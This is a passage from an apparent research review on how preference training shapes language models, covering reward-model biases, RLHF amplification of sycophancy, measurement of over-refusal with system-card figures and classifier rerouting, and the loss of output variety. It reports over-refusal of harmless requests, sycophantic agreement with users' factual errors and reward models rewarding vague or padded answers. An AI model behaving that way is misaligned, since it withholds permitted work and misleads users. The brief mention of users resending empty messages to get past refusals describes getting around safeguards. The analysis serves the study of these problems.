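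The researchers compared the reward models' rankings with those from EloEverything, a website where visitors had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of topics from Wikipedia, covering about 7,500 topics. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.29 between people and reward models and 0.55 between one reward model and another. Between people and reward models, it was 0.19 for the 100 topics that people ranked highest and 0.08 for the 100 they ranked lowest. The reward models agreed with people slightly more about the order of good things than about the order of bad things, but agreement was weak in both cases. For example, visitors put "Universe" first, while its average rank among the reward models was 320. The website also shows pictures and asks a different question, which may explain part of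 the mismatch.

Common words tended to score higher than rare ones of similar sentiment in five of the ten reward models for the "greatest" question and in eight for the "worst" question. The noncommittal replies "depends" and "impossible" also scored well on both questions. Christian and colleagues think the higher scores for common words may contribute to generic writing in trained models, but they did not train any models to test this.

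### Bonuses for lists, padding and vagueness

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of length and other features of answers by changing one feature at a time. GPT-4o wrote an answer, rewrote it to exaggerate a feature, and then rewrote that version to reduce the feature again. The researchers compared the two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would be present in both. They used 100 questions per feature, scored the answers with four reward models trained on the same public data, and had three people judge each pair.

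The reward models preferred the more structured version 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did. But they favored length and jargon more often than people did. They preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while the majority of annotators did so in 33.7%. For added jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%.

The result for length is compatible with PRISM, where participants gave longer answers higher scores. Longer answers in ordinary data often contain more information, whereas these rewrites mostly added words. A reward model trained on ordinary comparisons can't easily separate a preference for information from a preference for length.

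The result on vagueness is the most relevant to the complaint about blandness. GPT-4o rewrote specific answers about language research as broad overviews that mentioned many topics without explaining any. The reward models scored the vague version higher about 61% of the time, and their rankings differed from the human majority's in more than half the pairs.

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that annotators penalise vague claims less because such claims are harder to prove wrong. If so, penalising faults would encourage dull answers even if every fault found were real, because a writer can avoid errors by avoiding specifics. But they did not test this explanation. In their published example, the vague answer is a list of labelled points and the specific one is continuous prose, so the reward model may have been responding to the structure instead.

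The human verdicts also vary in quality. Three of the researchers judged vagueness themselves, and the published agreement rate implies that all three agreed on 57% of the pairs. For length, the three annotators all agreed on only about 16% of pairs, about what random voting would produce. The overall difference between 60% and 34% is still large, but the majority verdict on any single pair is a weak standard.

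In the 2,500 pairs the researchers examined from the reward models' training data, annotators chose the list 65.5% of the time when only one answer was in list form, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained jargon. In the rewritten pairs, the five features together had a correlation of 0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The reward models had apparently learned a stronger version of a modest pattern in the labels.

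More training reduced some of these preferences. The researchers took pairs from the same data, added jargon, padding or vagueness to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models on the altered pairs. Disagreement with people fell by 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, but the drop of 3 points for length was within the margin of error. RewardBench scores hardly changed. The reward models had been trained on too few examples in which vagueness counted as a fault, and training them to penalize it brought them closer to human preferences.

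### How agreement with the user is amplified

Reward models can also favour sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. In the same study, the AI judges chose the more agreeable answer about 75–85% of the time and people chose it about 50% of the time, but the reward models chose it less often than people did. Those pairs mostly concerned opinions. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied factual mistakes and worked out when training makes agreement more common.

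Their result builds on the formula for the best policy. For a prompt that contains a false belief, let g(y) be 1 if answer y endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. Then

change in the rate of agreement = Cov(g, e^(r/β)) / Z.

The covariance, taken over the reference model's answers, is positive if agreeing answers tend to have larger values of e^(r/β) than corrections do. Z is the average of e^(r/β) over the same answers. The result follows because the trained policy's rate of agreement is the average of g · e^(r/β) divided by Z, and subtracting the original rate, the average of g, leaves the covariance divided by Z.

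Suppose the reference model agrees with the user 30% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correction. With β at 1, the policy will agree 54% of the time. Training has made a behaviour that the reference model already had more common.

A reward model that correctly scores corrections higher on average can still encourage sycophancy through a few mistakes among its top scores, because the exponential gives the highest-scoring answers far more weight. Suppose corrections always score 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth, perhaps an unusually warm and fluent one, scores 4. Agreeing answers average only 0.4. With β at 5, which keeps the policy close to the reference model, agreement falls slightly, from 30% to 28%, but with β at 1 it rises to 50%.

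Shapira and colleagues trace the reward to the labellers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the score gap between two answers equals the log-odds of a labeller preferring one to the other, and log-odds grow quickly in magnitude as labellers near unanimity. In a hypothetical set of ten equally common comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction, labellers might prefer the agreeing answer 57% of the time in nine and 2% of the time in the tenth, where it contains a glaring error. They would then prefer agreement in 51.5% of all judgments, but the average log-odds would be −0.14, so corrections would get the higher average score.

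The same arithmetic applies to faults and merits generally. If nearly everyone rejects an answer with an obvious fault, but only a small majority prefers an excellent answer to an acceptable one, the fault produces a much larger gap in scores. The reward model would reflect people's choices accurately, and the imbalance would come from how many of them agree in each case.

To measure the effect in practice, the researchers used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The corrections had the higher average score for most questions, but the agreeing answers scored higher for roughly 30–40%.

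They then generated several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and less common on the rest. Across all the prompts, a model trained with reinforcement learning agreed with users' mistakes more often than the version that had only learned to imitate good answers.

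## How often trained models refuse harmless requests

Leading language models in late 2026 seldom refuse harmless requests when they run without added instructions or filters. Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, refused none of the harmless requests in the company's standard safety test when it ran without a system prompt. Its users still get refusals, but many of these come from instructions and filters that Anthropic adds to the trained model. Researchers can therefore infer little about a reward model from a refusal until they have ruled out other causes.

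### How researchers measure over-refusal

The best-known test is XSTest, the source of the refusal pairs in RewardBench. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues wrote 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. One safe prompt asks how to kill a Python process, and an unsafe one asks how to kill a person. To answer the first and refuse the second, a model has to recognise what the user wants rather than react to the word "kill". Other safe prompts use figures of speech or ask about historical violence.

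XSTest is now too small to separate the best models. It has 250 harmless prompts, so one refusal changes the score by 0.4 percentage points. A model that refuses 0.3% of harmless prompts has about a 47% chance of refusing none of the 250.

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) is much larger because language models wrote the prompts. A model produced harmful requests and rewrote them as harmless ones that still sounded alarming, and a panel of AI judges discarded the rewrites that were still harmful. The dataset contains about 80,000 harmless prompts, including roughly 1,000 hard ones, and 600 harmful prompts. The judges can make mistakes, so some refusals that count as errors may be correct. Refusal rates on the hard prompts are also a poor guide to everyday use, because Cui and colleagues selected those prompts for the refusals they provoked.

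Both tests include harmful requests because a model can easily get a low refusal rate on harmless ones. Suppose four models each receive 100 harmless and 100 harmful requests.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 0 | 0 | 100 of 200 |
| Permissive | 2 | 40 | 138 of 200 |
| Cautious | 6 | 98 | 192 of 200 |
| Refuses at random | 50 | 50 | 100 of 200 |

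The model that answers everything has the lowest over-refusal rate. The permissive model also has a lower rate than the cautious one, although it helps with 60 harmful requests and the cautious model helps with only 2. Calculating the refusal rate over all 200 requests doesn't solve the problem, because a model that refuses at random and a model that never makes a mistake both refuse half of them.

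Researchers also have to decide what counts as a refusal. Searching for phrases such as "I can't" is easy, but a model may announce a refusal and then comply, or deliver something other than what the user asked for without saying so. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore labelled each response as full compliance, partial compliance or non-compliance based only on what it delivered. Two of the researchers labelled the same 100 responses and agreed on every one. GPT-5.5, acting as an AI judge, matched the human labels on 95.

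Five errors in 100 matter little in that study, which used harmful prompts that 16 recent models complied with only 21% of the time. Errors matter much more when refusals are rare. If a judge mislabels 1% of helpful answers as refusals, a model that never refuses gets an over-refusal rate of 1%, which is higher than nearly all the rates that Anthropic now reports. Judges can disagree on more than 1% of answers. In a study of chat logs, Kireyev had two AI models label the first answer in each conversation, and they agreed on 89%.

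### Rates in 2026

The most detailed current figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Anthropic tests its models on harmless and harmful prompts from the same 16 policy areas, in seven languages. It counts a harmless prompt as refused if the model declines to engage with it. For a harmful prompt, it checks whether the response facilitated the harm, so both a refusal and a safe redirection count as successes.

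| Model | Harmless refused, no system prompt | Harmless refused, in the app | Harmful handled safely, no system prompt | Harmful handled safely, in the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 96.94% | 99.54% |

Models that refused fewer harmless requests were not always less safe. Without a system prompt, Fable 5 refused far fewer harmless requests than Sonnet 5 and handled harmful ones at least as well. In the app, Fable 5.1 did better than Sonnet 5 on both measures.

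Fable 5.1 scored perfectly on harmless requests but had the lowest score on harmful ones. Most of its shortfall against Opus 5 came from requests about illegal drugs. In one case, the model declined to give an injection dose but described in detail how to inject more safely. Anthropic deliberately grades strictly and counted many such responses as failures, even when they discouraged drug use.

On the harmless half, by contrast, an answer that engages with the request but is vague or leaves out the useful part would probably not count as a refusal. A refusal rate near zero therefore means that the model rarely refuses these prompts outright, but it may still give evasive answers.

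Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks after Fable 5.1, describes a similar balance. The model rarely refused harmless requests, and it handled single harmful requests slightly less safely than Opus 5, again mainly on illegal drugs. When it worked as an agent on security tasks without Anthropic's extra safeguards, it helped with legitimate and dual-use work more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious tasks least often. Its greater helpfulness on legitimate work may therefore come partly from a greater willingness to help with anything, although a user who had only legitimate tasks would see it as progress.

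Refusal rates have fallen far since 2023, though not steadily. Röttger and colleagues found that Llama 2, a 2023 model, fully refused 38% of XSTest's safe prompts with its default system prompt. *Claude Opus 4.5: Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, gives 2025 rates on Anthropic's own test of 0.13% for Opus 4.1, 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.23% for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5's refusals were mostly on prompts about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking.

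Refusal rates also differ between subjects. On child safety, Opus 4.6 refused 0.67% of harmless requests and its successor, Claude Mythos Preview, refused 0.04%, according to *Section 8* of an online summary of the Mythos Preview system card. Anthropic revises its tests between releases, so small differences between system cards may come from changes in the prompts or grading.

For an outside audit, *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) collected 3,121 Wikipedia passages on 421 social issues. During the summer of 2025, they repeatedly asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, and DeepSeek's chatbot, to reproduce the passages. They chose encyclopedia text because its neutral tone meant that a refusal would most likely be a reaction to the subject. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%.

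GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, which is consistent with OpenAI's stated policy. DeepSeek's model often refused on subjects politically sensitive in China, where the law requires generated content to reflect "core socialist values". Those refusals have a legal explanation that doesn't depend on whether annotators notice faults more easily than merits. These refusal rates are not directly comparable with Anthropic's, because copying a long passage is a different task from answering a question.

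### Instructions added after training

The first two columns of Anthropic's table compare each model with and without the instructions it receives in the app. Fable 5.1 refused 0% of harmless requests without the instructions and 0.34% with them. Its weights and reasoning setting were the same in both cases, so the increase is hard to attribute to its reward model, though training may have affected how readily it follows cautious instructions.

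The instructions prevented about 49 harmful responses per 1,000 harmful requests and added about 3 refusals per 1,000 harmless ones. If both kinds of request were equally common, the instructions would prevent many more harmful responses than they added refusals. But real users send far more harmless requests. If harmless requests on these sensitive subjects are 100 times as common, the instructions add about 7 needless refusals for each harmful response they prevent. Whether that is a good trade depends on how serious the harm would have been.

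Developers also use system prompts to correct problems quickly. Anthropic reports in its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that the model had become worse at handling some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that changes to the app's system prompt largely fixed this. The fix applied only in the app, and a company that builds its own product on the same model has to write its own instructions. The same model can therefore refuse at different rates in different products.

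Llama 2 shows the same effect, with much higher refusal rates. Removing its default system prompt cut its rate of full refusals on XSTest's safe prompts from 38% to 14%. Unlike Fable 5.1, it still refused a considerable share of harmless requests, which must have been due to its training.

### Filters that block or reroute requests

Anthropic ran the tests in the table without the classifiers that monitor Fable 5.1 in normal use. These separate models screen for dangerous requests, mainly in cybersecurity and biology, and can block an exchange that the language model would have continued. The published over-refusal rates therefore exclude refusals caused by the classifiers, which affect some users far more than the model's own caution does.

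Independent tests of the earlier Fable 5 show how large the effect can be. When its classifiers flagged a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, could answer instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article from DeepLearning.AI, says that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis recorded such a switch on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly science questions. Vals AI, another evaluation company, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Without the classifiers, Fable 5 had refused 0.01% of Anthropic's own harmless prompts.

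These figures measure different things, because the benchmark questions include technical material that Anthropic may have meant to restrict. But a user with a legitimate biology question would gain little from the model's own willingness to answer. Vals AI published one set of scores that included the fallback answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Only the second shows how often Fable 5 itself did not answer.

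Users can also mistake rerouting for a decline in a model's ability. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) recalls that users complained in July 2026 that Fable 5 had become less capable after a temporary withdrawal. An outside test found that the weights were unchanged and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. A count of refusals would have missed this because users still received answers.

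For the next version, Anthropic published scores for both Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards. Since their weights are identical, the difference between their scores measures the effect of the safeguards. As paddo reports, Fable 5.1 lost 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, because tasks that had nothing to do with cybersecurity triggered its cybersecurity safeguards.

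Some of these false alarms are deliberate. Anthropic says it left a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking, while it works on the classifiers' accuracy. To measure how often the classifiers block harmless work, it sampled real cybersecurity conversations with older Claude models and had an AI judge pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked far fewer of these than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's and Sonnet 5's. A classifier can therefore become stricter because the model has become more capable, even if the model's preferences stay the same.

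Anthropic also blocks some requests that it knows may be innocent. Fable 5.1 can search source code for security flaws, because defenders usually have that code. It can't search compiled programs for them, which is more useful to attackers, although some people have harmless reasons to do so. Refusing these people follows the policy, but from their point of view it is still an over-refusal.

The classifiers also caught every example in Anthropic's main test of harmful cybersecurity requests. In a separate test by the security company Gray Swan, an automated attacker tried 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions and got useful information on two, both dual-use. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the versions released in November, which share one underlying model, with stronger cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable.

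### Which comparisons isolate the reward model

A refusal can also come from training, either because refusing earned a higher reward or because the model imitated refusals in supervised examples. Researchers can distinguish these causes from the effects of system prompts and classifiers only by changing one factor at a time.

| Possible cause | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Safety data used to train the reward model | Refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.9% to 15.3% (Mu and colleagues) |
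| Supervised examples | Stock refusal phrase or explanation | The phrase contributed substantially to false refusals (*Refuse without Refusal*) |
| System prompt | Instructions given to the same weights | Refusals rose from 0% to 0.34% (Anthropic, Fable 5.1) |
| Outside classifier | Safeguards around the same weights | Terminal-Bench score fell by 5.1 points (paddo, Fable 5.1) |

The four effects were measured in different units or on different tests, so they can't be ranked by size. Mu and colleagues' comparison shows that human safety labels can cause over-refusal through a reward model. It doesn't show that preference labels cause it in general, because the policy trained only on helpfulness data refused less than 2% of harmless requests.

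The Qwen team's experiment comes closest to a before-and-after comparison of both refusals and helpfulness. Training the same starting model with the guard-only reward raised refusals and lowered helpfulness, while training it with the hybrid reward did the reverse.

Anthropic still uses workers' choices between answers to improve its models, yet Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless prompts when tested without a system prompt. Preference training evidently doesn't have to leave a model prone to refusing harmless requests. The result can't show whether the reward models were biased toward refusing them, because other training could have cancelled out that bias.

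During development, Anthropic also produces a "helpful-only" version of each model, without the usual safeguards. Comparing its refusals with those of the finished model would show how much safety training adds as a whole. For Fable 5.1, the increase on these prompts cannot be above zero. The comparison would be more informative for Sonnet 5, which refused 0.59% even without a system prompt. It would still not separate the effect of the reward from that of the supervised examples, and both often follow the same guidelines.

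Outside auditors can rarely tell why a model refuses a request. Dai and colleagues saw GPT-4.1 refuse much more material related to Israel in August 2025, months after its release, and saw GPT-5 begin to refuse material on medication abortion in early September. OpenAI had announced neither change. The timing suggests that OpenAI changed something after the original training, but an outsider can't tell whether it retrained the model, edited its hidden instructions or adjusted a filter. Error messages can sometimes help identify the cause. In the study by Li, Wang and colleagues, 2% of requests returned an error showing that a safety filter had blocked them, so the researchers could count those separately from the models' own refusals.

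### What refusals cost users

Kireyev estimates how much refusals bother people, which a refusal rate does not measure, by comparing near-identical prompts, some refused and some answered. In logs from the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, for example, ten conversations opened with the same request for a cartoon episode in which one character hypnotises her cousin. The model refused nine times and complied once.

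Few prompts have exact duplicates, so Kireyev also used a statistical model to adjust for the content of each prompt and its score from an automated moderation system. Users of the chatbot Koala-13b were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, but the adjusted difference was only 3 points. People who send risky prompts tend to leave sooner whatever the reply, so the unadjusted difference overstates the effect of a refusal.

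Seven combinations of model and user group showed a clear drop in continued conversation. The largest drop, 17.4 points, was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. Later versions from November 2023 and January 2024 had drops of 13.4 and 9.8 points. In the November version's logs, 36% to 41% of users continued after an answer, so a 13.4-point drop is equivalent to losing about a third of them.

Only some of the other six combinations are evidence that refusals were harmless. For GPT-4.1-mini, the estimate was close to zero and the 95% confidence interval excluded any drop larger than 0.7 points. For GPT-4o-mini in a sample with many risky prompts, the interval ran from a drop of 11.5 points to a rise of 1.8, which is too wide to show whether refusals did harm.

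The effect of a refusal also depends on the type of user. The same version of GPT-4o lost 7.6 points per refusal in ordinary traffic but 2.9 points in the sample with many risky prompts. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a positive estimate, although its interval included zero. After a refusal, 78% of the users' non-empty messages repeated or escalated the request. Many others sent empty messages, which made the model generate a new reply that often contained the content it had just refused. These users stayed to get around the refusal.

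Different wording may make a refusal less likely to discourage users from continuing. For the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, short refusals lowered the chance of another message by 16.6 percentage points and long ones by 9.6. This fits the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, in which participants disliked flat refusals most. But Kireyev did not randomly assign the length, so the model may have given short and long refusals to different kinds of requests.

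All the prompts had at least a slight signal from the moderation system, and some were obvious attempts to bypass safety rules. Kireyev's estimates therefore cover justified and needless refusals together. Users might react worse to a needless refusal, because they have done nothing wrong and have no reason to expect it. To test this, the study would have to label each request as harmful or harmless. Its users came from free research demonstrations of models released between 2023 and 2025, so paying customers of current products may react differently.

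### What votes against refusals would teach a reward model

Votes record dislike more directly than continued conversation does. In Pasch's figures from Chatbot Arena, ethical refusals won 8% of comparisons, while ordinary answers won 36%. The Bradley–Terry model can convert these win rates into a rough estimate of what a reward model would learn.

If the developer discards ties, an ethical refusal wins 8 comparisons for every 51 it loses. The other answer therefore scores log(51/8), or about 1.85 points, higher. If a reference model refuses 10% of requests, training on that gap with β at 1 would reduce the refusal rate to 1.7%.

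How ties are counted makes a large difference. If each tie (41% of comparisons) counts as half a win, the refusal's share rises to 28.5%, the gap shrinks to 0.92 points and the trained model refuses 4.2% of the time. Some ties may be comparisons in which both models refused, which provide no evidence about whether voters prefer an answer to a refusal. Counting those as half-wins would make the reward model penalize refusals too little.

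In either case, the labels would train the policy to refuse less, even when it should refuse. The reward model could learn to score refusals of dangerous requests higher only if voters preferred those refusals. Pasch's voters were more forgiving of refusals when requests were highly sensitive, but when Movva and colleagues examined the clearest refusals, they found that voters had overwhelmingly chosen the unsafe answer.

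If continued conversation were the reward, a model would earn credit when a user stayed to retry a refused request, as many users of GPT-3.5 Turbo did, and lose credit when a satisfied user left with the answer. Neither votes nor follow-up messages record whether a request was harmless, so a developer who wants to reduce only needless refusals has to collect that judgment separately.

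## Why trained models give bland and similar answers

A model that never refuses can still give dull answers, and a refusal test would not detect this. In several controlled comparisons, preference training made a model's answers less varied. But in one recent family of models, the earlier imitation stage removed more variety than the preference stage. Researchers have proposed four main explanations for why preference training reduces variety, and only one requires penalties for violations.

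### Three kinds of blandness

A model may give nearly the same answer every time, write in a generic style, or avoid taking a position. These traits don't always occur together. For example, a model may defend the same firm opinion in every answer, or word each answer differently and still avoid taking a position.

To measure variety, researchers sample several answers to one prompt and compare them. The simplest measure counts the different word sequences in the answers. Another turns each answer into an embedding and subtracts the average similarity between embeddings from 1, which gives 0 when all the answers have the same meaning. A third uses a classifier to check how often statements in one answer contradict those in another or follow from them. The Vendi score converts similarities into an effective number of distinct answers, so two answers with a similarity of 0.8 count as about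 1.4 distinct answers.

A model's answers can become more varied in wording while becoming more alike in meaning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared stories by the open model Olmo 3 before and after post-training. The score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

Models often use the same generic style across different prompts, which the essay *Generative AI mode collapse* calls "ChatGPTese". Researchers can measure it by counting names and phrases that recur more often than they do in human writing. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma models overuse the name Elara, while other models overuse Elias. Such clichés can come straight from the training examples. The paper cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a recurring pattern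 of Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

Unwillingness to take a position is the hardest of the three to measure. A direct test would have judges mark whether each answer to a disputed question commits to a view. The contradiction measure is only a rough substitute, because neither sixteen copies of a firm opinion nor sixteen evasive summaries would contain contradictions. On questions from PRISM, answers from the Instruct version of Olmo 3 no longer contradicted one another on balance, while those from the Think version, which reasons before it answers, still did. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the Think version's contradictions came from a range of views or from incoherence.

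### Variety before and after preference training

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared models that had only learned to imitate good answers with versions of the same models after RLHF. Each model wrote 16 answers to each of 500 inputs, which were either Reddit posts to summarise or instructions to follow. RLHF substantially reduced the variety among answers to the same input. On some measures, even answers to different inputs became more alike. But the RLHF models also coped better with unfamiliar kinds of input.

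West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, tested tasks where being predictable hurts performance. They compared the base version of Llama 3.1, which had no post-training, with four post-trained versions. When asked for a random number from 0 to 10, the post-trained models strongly favoured 7. The base model also gave 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin, so post-training had increased an existing bias.

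In a game of hide-and-seek, the model chose a hiding place, and a program that could see the model's probabilities searched the most likely one. The score was the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses, and a player who hid at random would score about 71. The 70-billion-parameter base model scored 51. Training by imitation made the model more predictable and lowered its score to 6, and adding direct preference optimization lowered it further, to −30. In a small poetry contest, human judges found the base models' poems the most original in every case, while the post-trained models wrote more pleasant ones.

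Karouzos and colleagues followed three versions of Olmo 3 through post-training. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers varied in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a share of the base model's variety.

| Version | Imitation | Direct preference optimization | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
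| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | −7% | 93% |

The Think version lost most of its variety before it was trained on any preference pairs. Its imitation data came from only two other models, while the Instruct version learned from a wider mix of sources and lost less variety at that stage. The preference stage then removed more variety from the Instruct version, which had more remaining. The RL-Zero models, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, kept nearly all of their variety.

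Even with these figures, preference training may still have contributed to the effect of the imitation stage, because the models that supplied the examples, including DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4, had already been through post-training. Olmo 3 may have copied patterns that another developer's reward model had rewarded.

Other studies reach different conclusions about where in training variety is lost. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites work by Liu in which imitation training preserved variety and direct preference optimization reduced it. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reports that the two stages have different effects on the variety of whole answers and on the spread of next-word predictions. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that some models are more varied than the human data they should match.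 The effect on variety seems to depend heavily on the data used at each stage.

Answers can get better even as they become less varied. The base version of Olmo 3 wrote an effective 6.9 distinct stories per prompt, while the finished Think and Instruct versions wrote about 2.6. Yet an AI judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The RL-Zero models kept the variety but won only about half of their comparisons. A reader who wants one good story is better off with a finished model, and the sameness matters only to someone who reads many.

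### How alike are different models?

The best-known evidence that models give similar answers comes from comparing finished models. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) sampled 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, and reported 25 models in detail. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, beginning "Empower Your Journey".

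Those similarities are far above the 0.1 to 0.2 scored by pairs of answers to unrelated requests. But any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary, as Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*. In the same data, they picked out pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8.

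Some convergence remains after this correction. Jiang and colleagues found that 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. When the researchers asked for a metaphor involving time, 90% of the answers in the original data mentioned a river.

However, people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither team has human answers to compare with the models' answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Time also produced some of the least varied answers among the 12 topics they tested. The evidence shows that models often repeat themselves, but it doesn't show how much more they do so than people would.

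*Artificial Hivemind* also can't show that preference training caused the similarity, because it doesn't compare models before and after that stage. The models could also give similar answers because they were trained on the same internet text or on one another's outputs, and Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open.

### Explanation 1: penalties

If a reward only penalizes faults, and does so without error, it doesn't change the relative odds of faultless answers. This follows from the formula for the best policy. The reward still reduces total variety because it makes wrong answers rarer, and wrong answers differ from right ones and from each other. Some of the measured loss of variety may therefore be just the removal of mistakes.

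To estimate how much of the lost variety came from removing errors, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among all 16 answers and then among only the correct ones. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, 38% of the loss remained among correct answers, so most of it came from removing errors. On IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys exact formatting instructions, 83% remained, so removing errors explains little of the loss.

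Penalties make good answers more alike only if they fall on some good answers more than others, as they did in the earlier calculation with false alarms. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models favor vague answers, which would fit this pattern but could equally reflect a bonus for vagueness. Results from mathematics, where false alarms are rare, count against this explanation, because training only on wrong solutions preserved variety.

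### Explanation 2: a preference for typical text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that annotators favour familiar text. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have seen before and to trust what is easy to read. If annotators carry this habit into their labels, even a perfect reward model will learn it. The researchers describe the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π₀(y | x) + ε(x).

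Here r_true is the real usefulness of answer y to prompt x, and ε is a noise term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The model π₀ is the base model, and the probability it gives an answer stands in for how typical the text is. The weight α is positive if annotators favour typical text. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

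When several answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the exponent γ changes their relative probabilities. Suppose a base model produces three equally good jokes with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. With γ at 5, the trained model's probabilities are 92%, 7% and 1%, even though none of the jokes has a fault to penalize.

The researchers estimated α using HelpSteer, an Nvidia dataset with separate ratings for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings and tested whether the more probable answer got the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both with a standard error of 0.07. With the first model, an answer that was more typical by one standard deviation had 42% higher odds of being rated more helpful.

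That bias is modest, but weak anchoring to the reference model can enlarge it. A reward model that learned the bias exactly would score the more typical answer 0.35 points higher. Training would then multiply that answer's odds by 1.42 with β at 1, and by about 33 with β at 0.1. The figure of 0.57 cannot be used directly in the formula for γ, because the researchers estimated it from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer.

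Equally correct answers can also differ in quality. Clear, coherent prose is probably both more helpful and more predictable than muddled prose, so the estimate may partly reflect real differences in quality. The same objection applies to a broader check in *Verbalized Sampling*, in which five base models assigned the preferred answer a higher probability in about 52% to 62% of pairs across four preference datasets.

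The paper's main test is a change of prompt. Instead of asking for one joke about coffee, a user asks for five jokes with their probabilities. The theory predicts that a model whose single answers have collapsed onto the most typical joke can still write out a spread of jokes like the one it learned before preference training. Variety rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 in creative writing. Human raters also judged the answers more different from one another, on a scale from 1 to 4:

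| Task | One answer at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a list produced nearly all of the gain. Asking for probabilities made more difference for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that, on its own tasks, the method did no better than asking the model to list all the answers it could.

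The experiment shows that trained models can still produce much of the variety that their single answers lack. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found the same gap in a simpler task. Models asked to pick at random among equally likely options gave the same one more than 94% of the time, though they could describe the correct distribution. But a list prompt would increase variety no matter what had narrowed the single answers, so its success is weak evidence that annotators' taste was the cause.

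### Explanation 3: averaging over people who disagree

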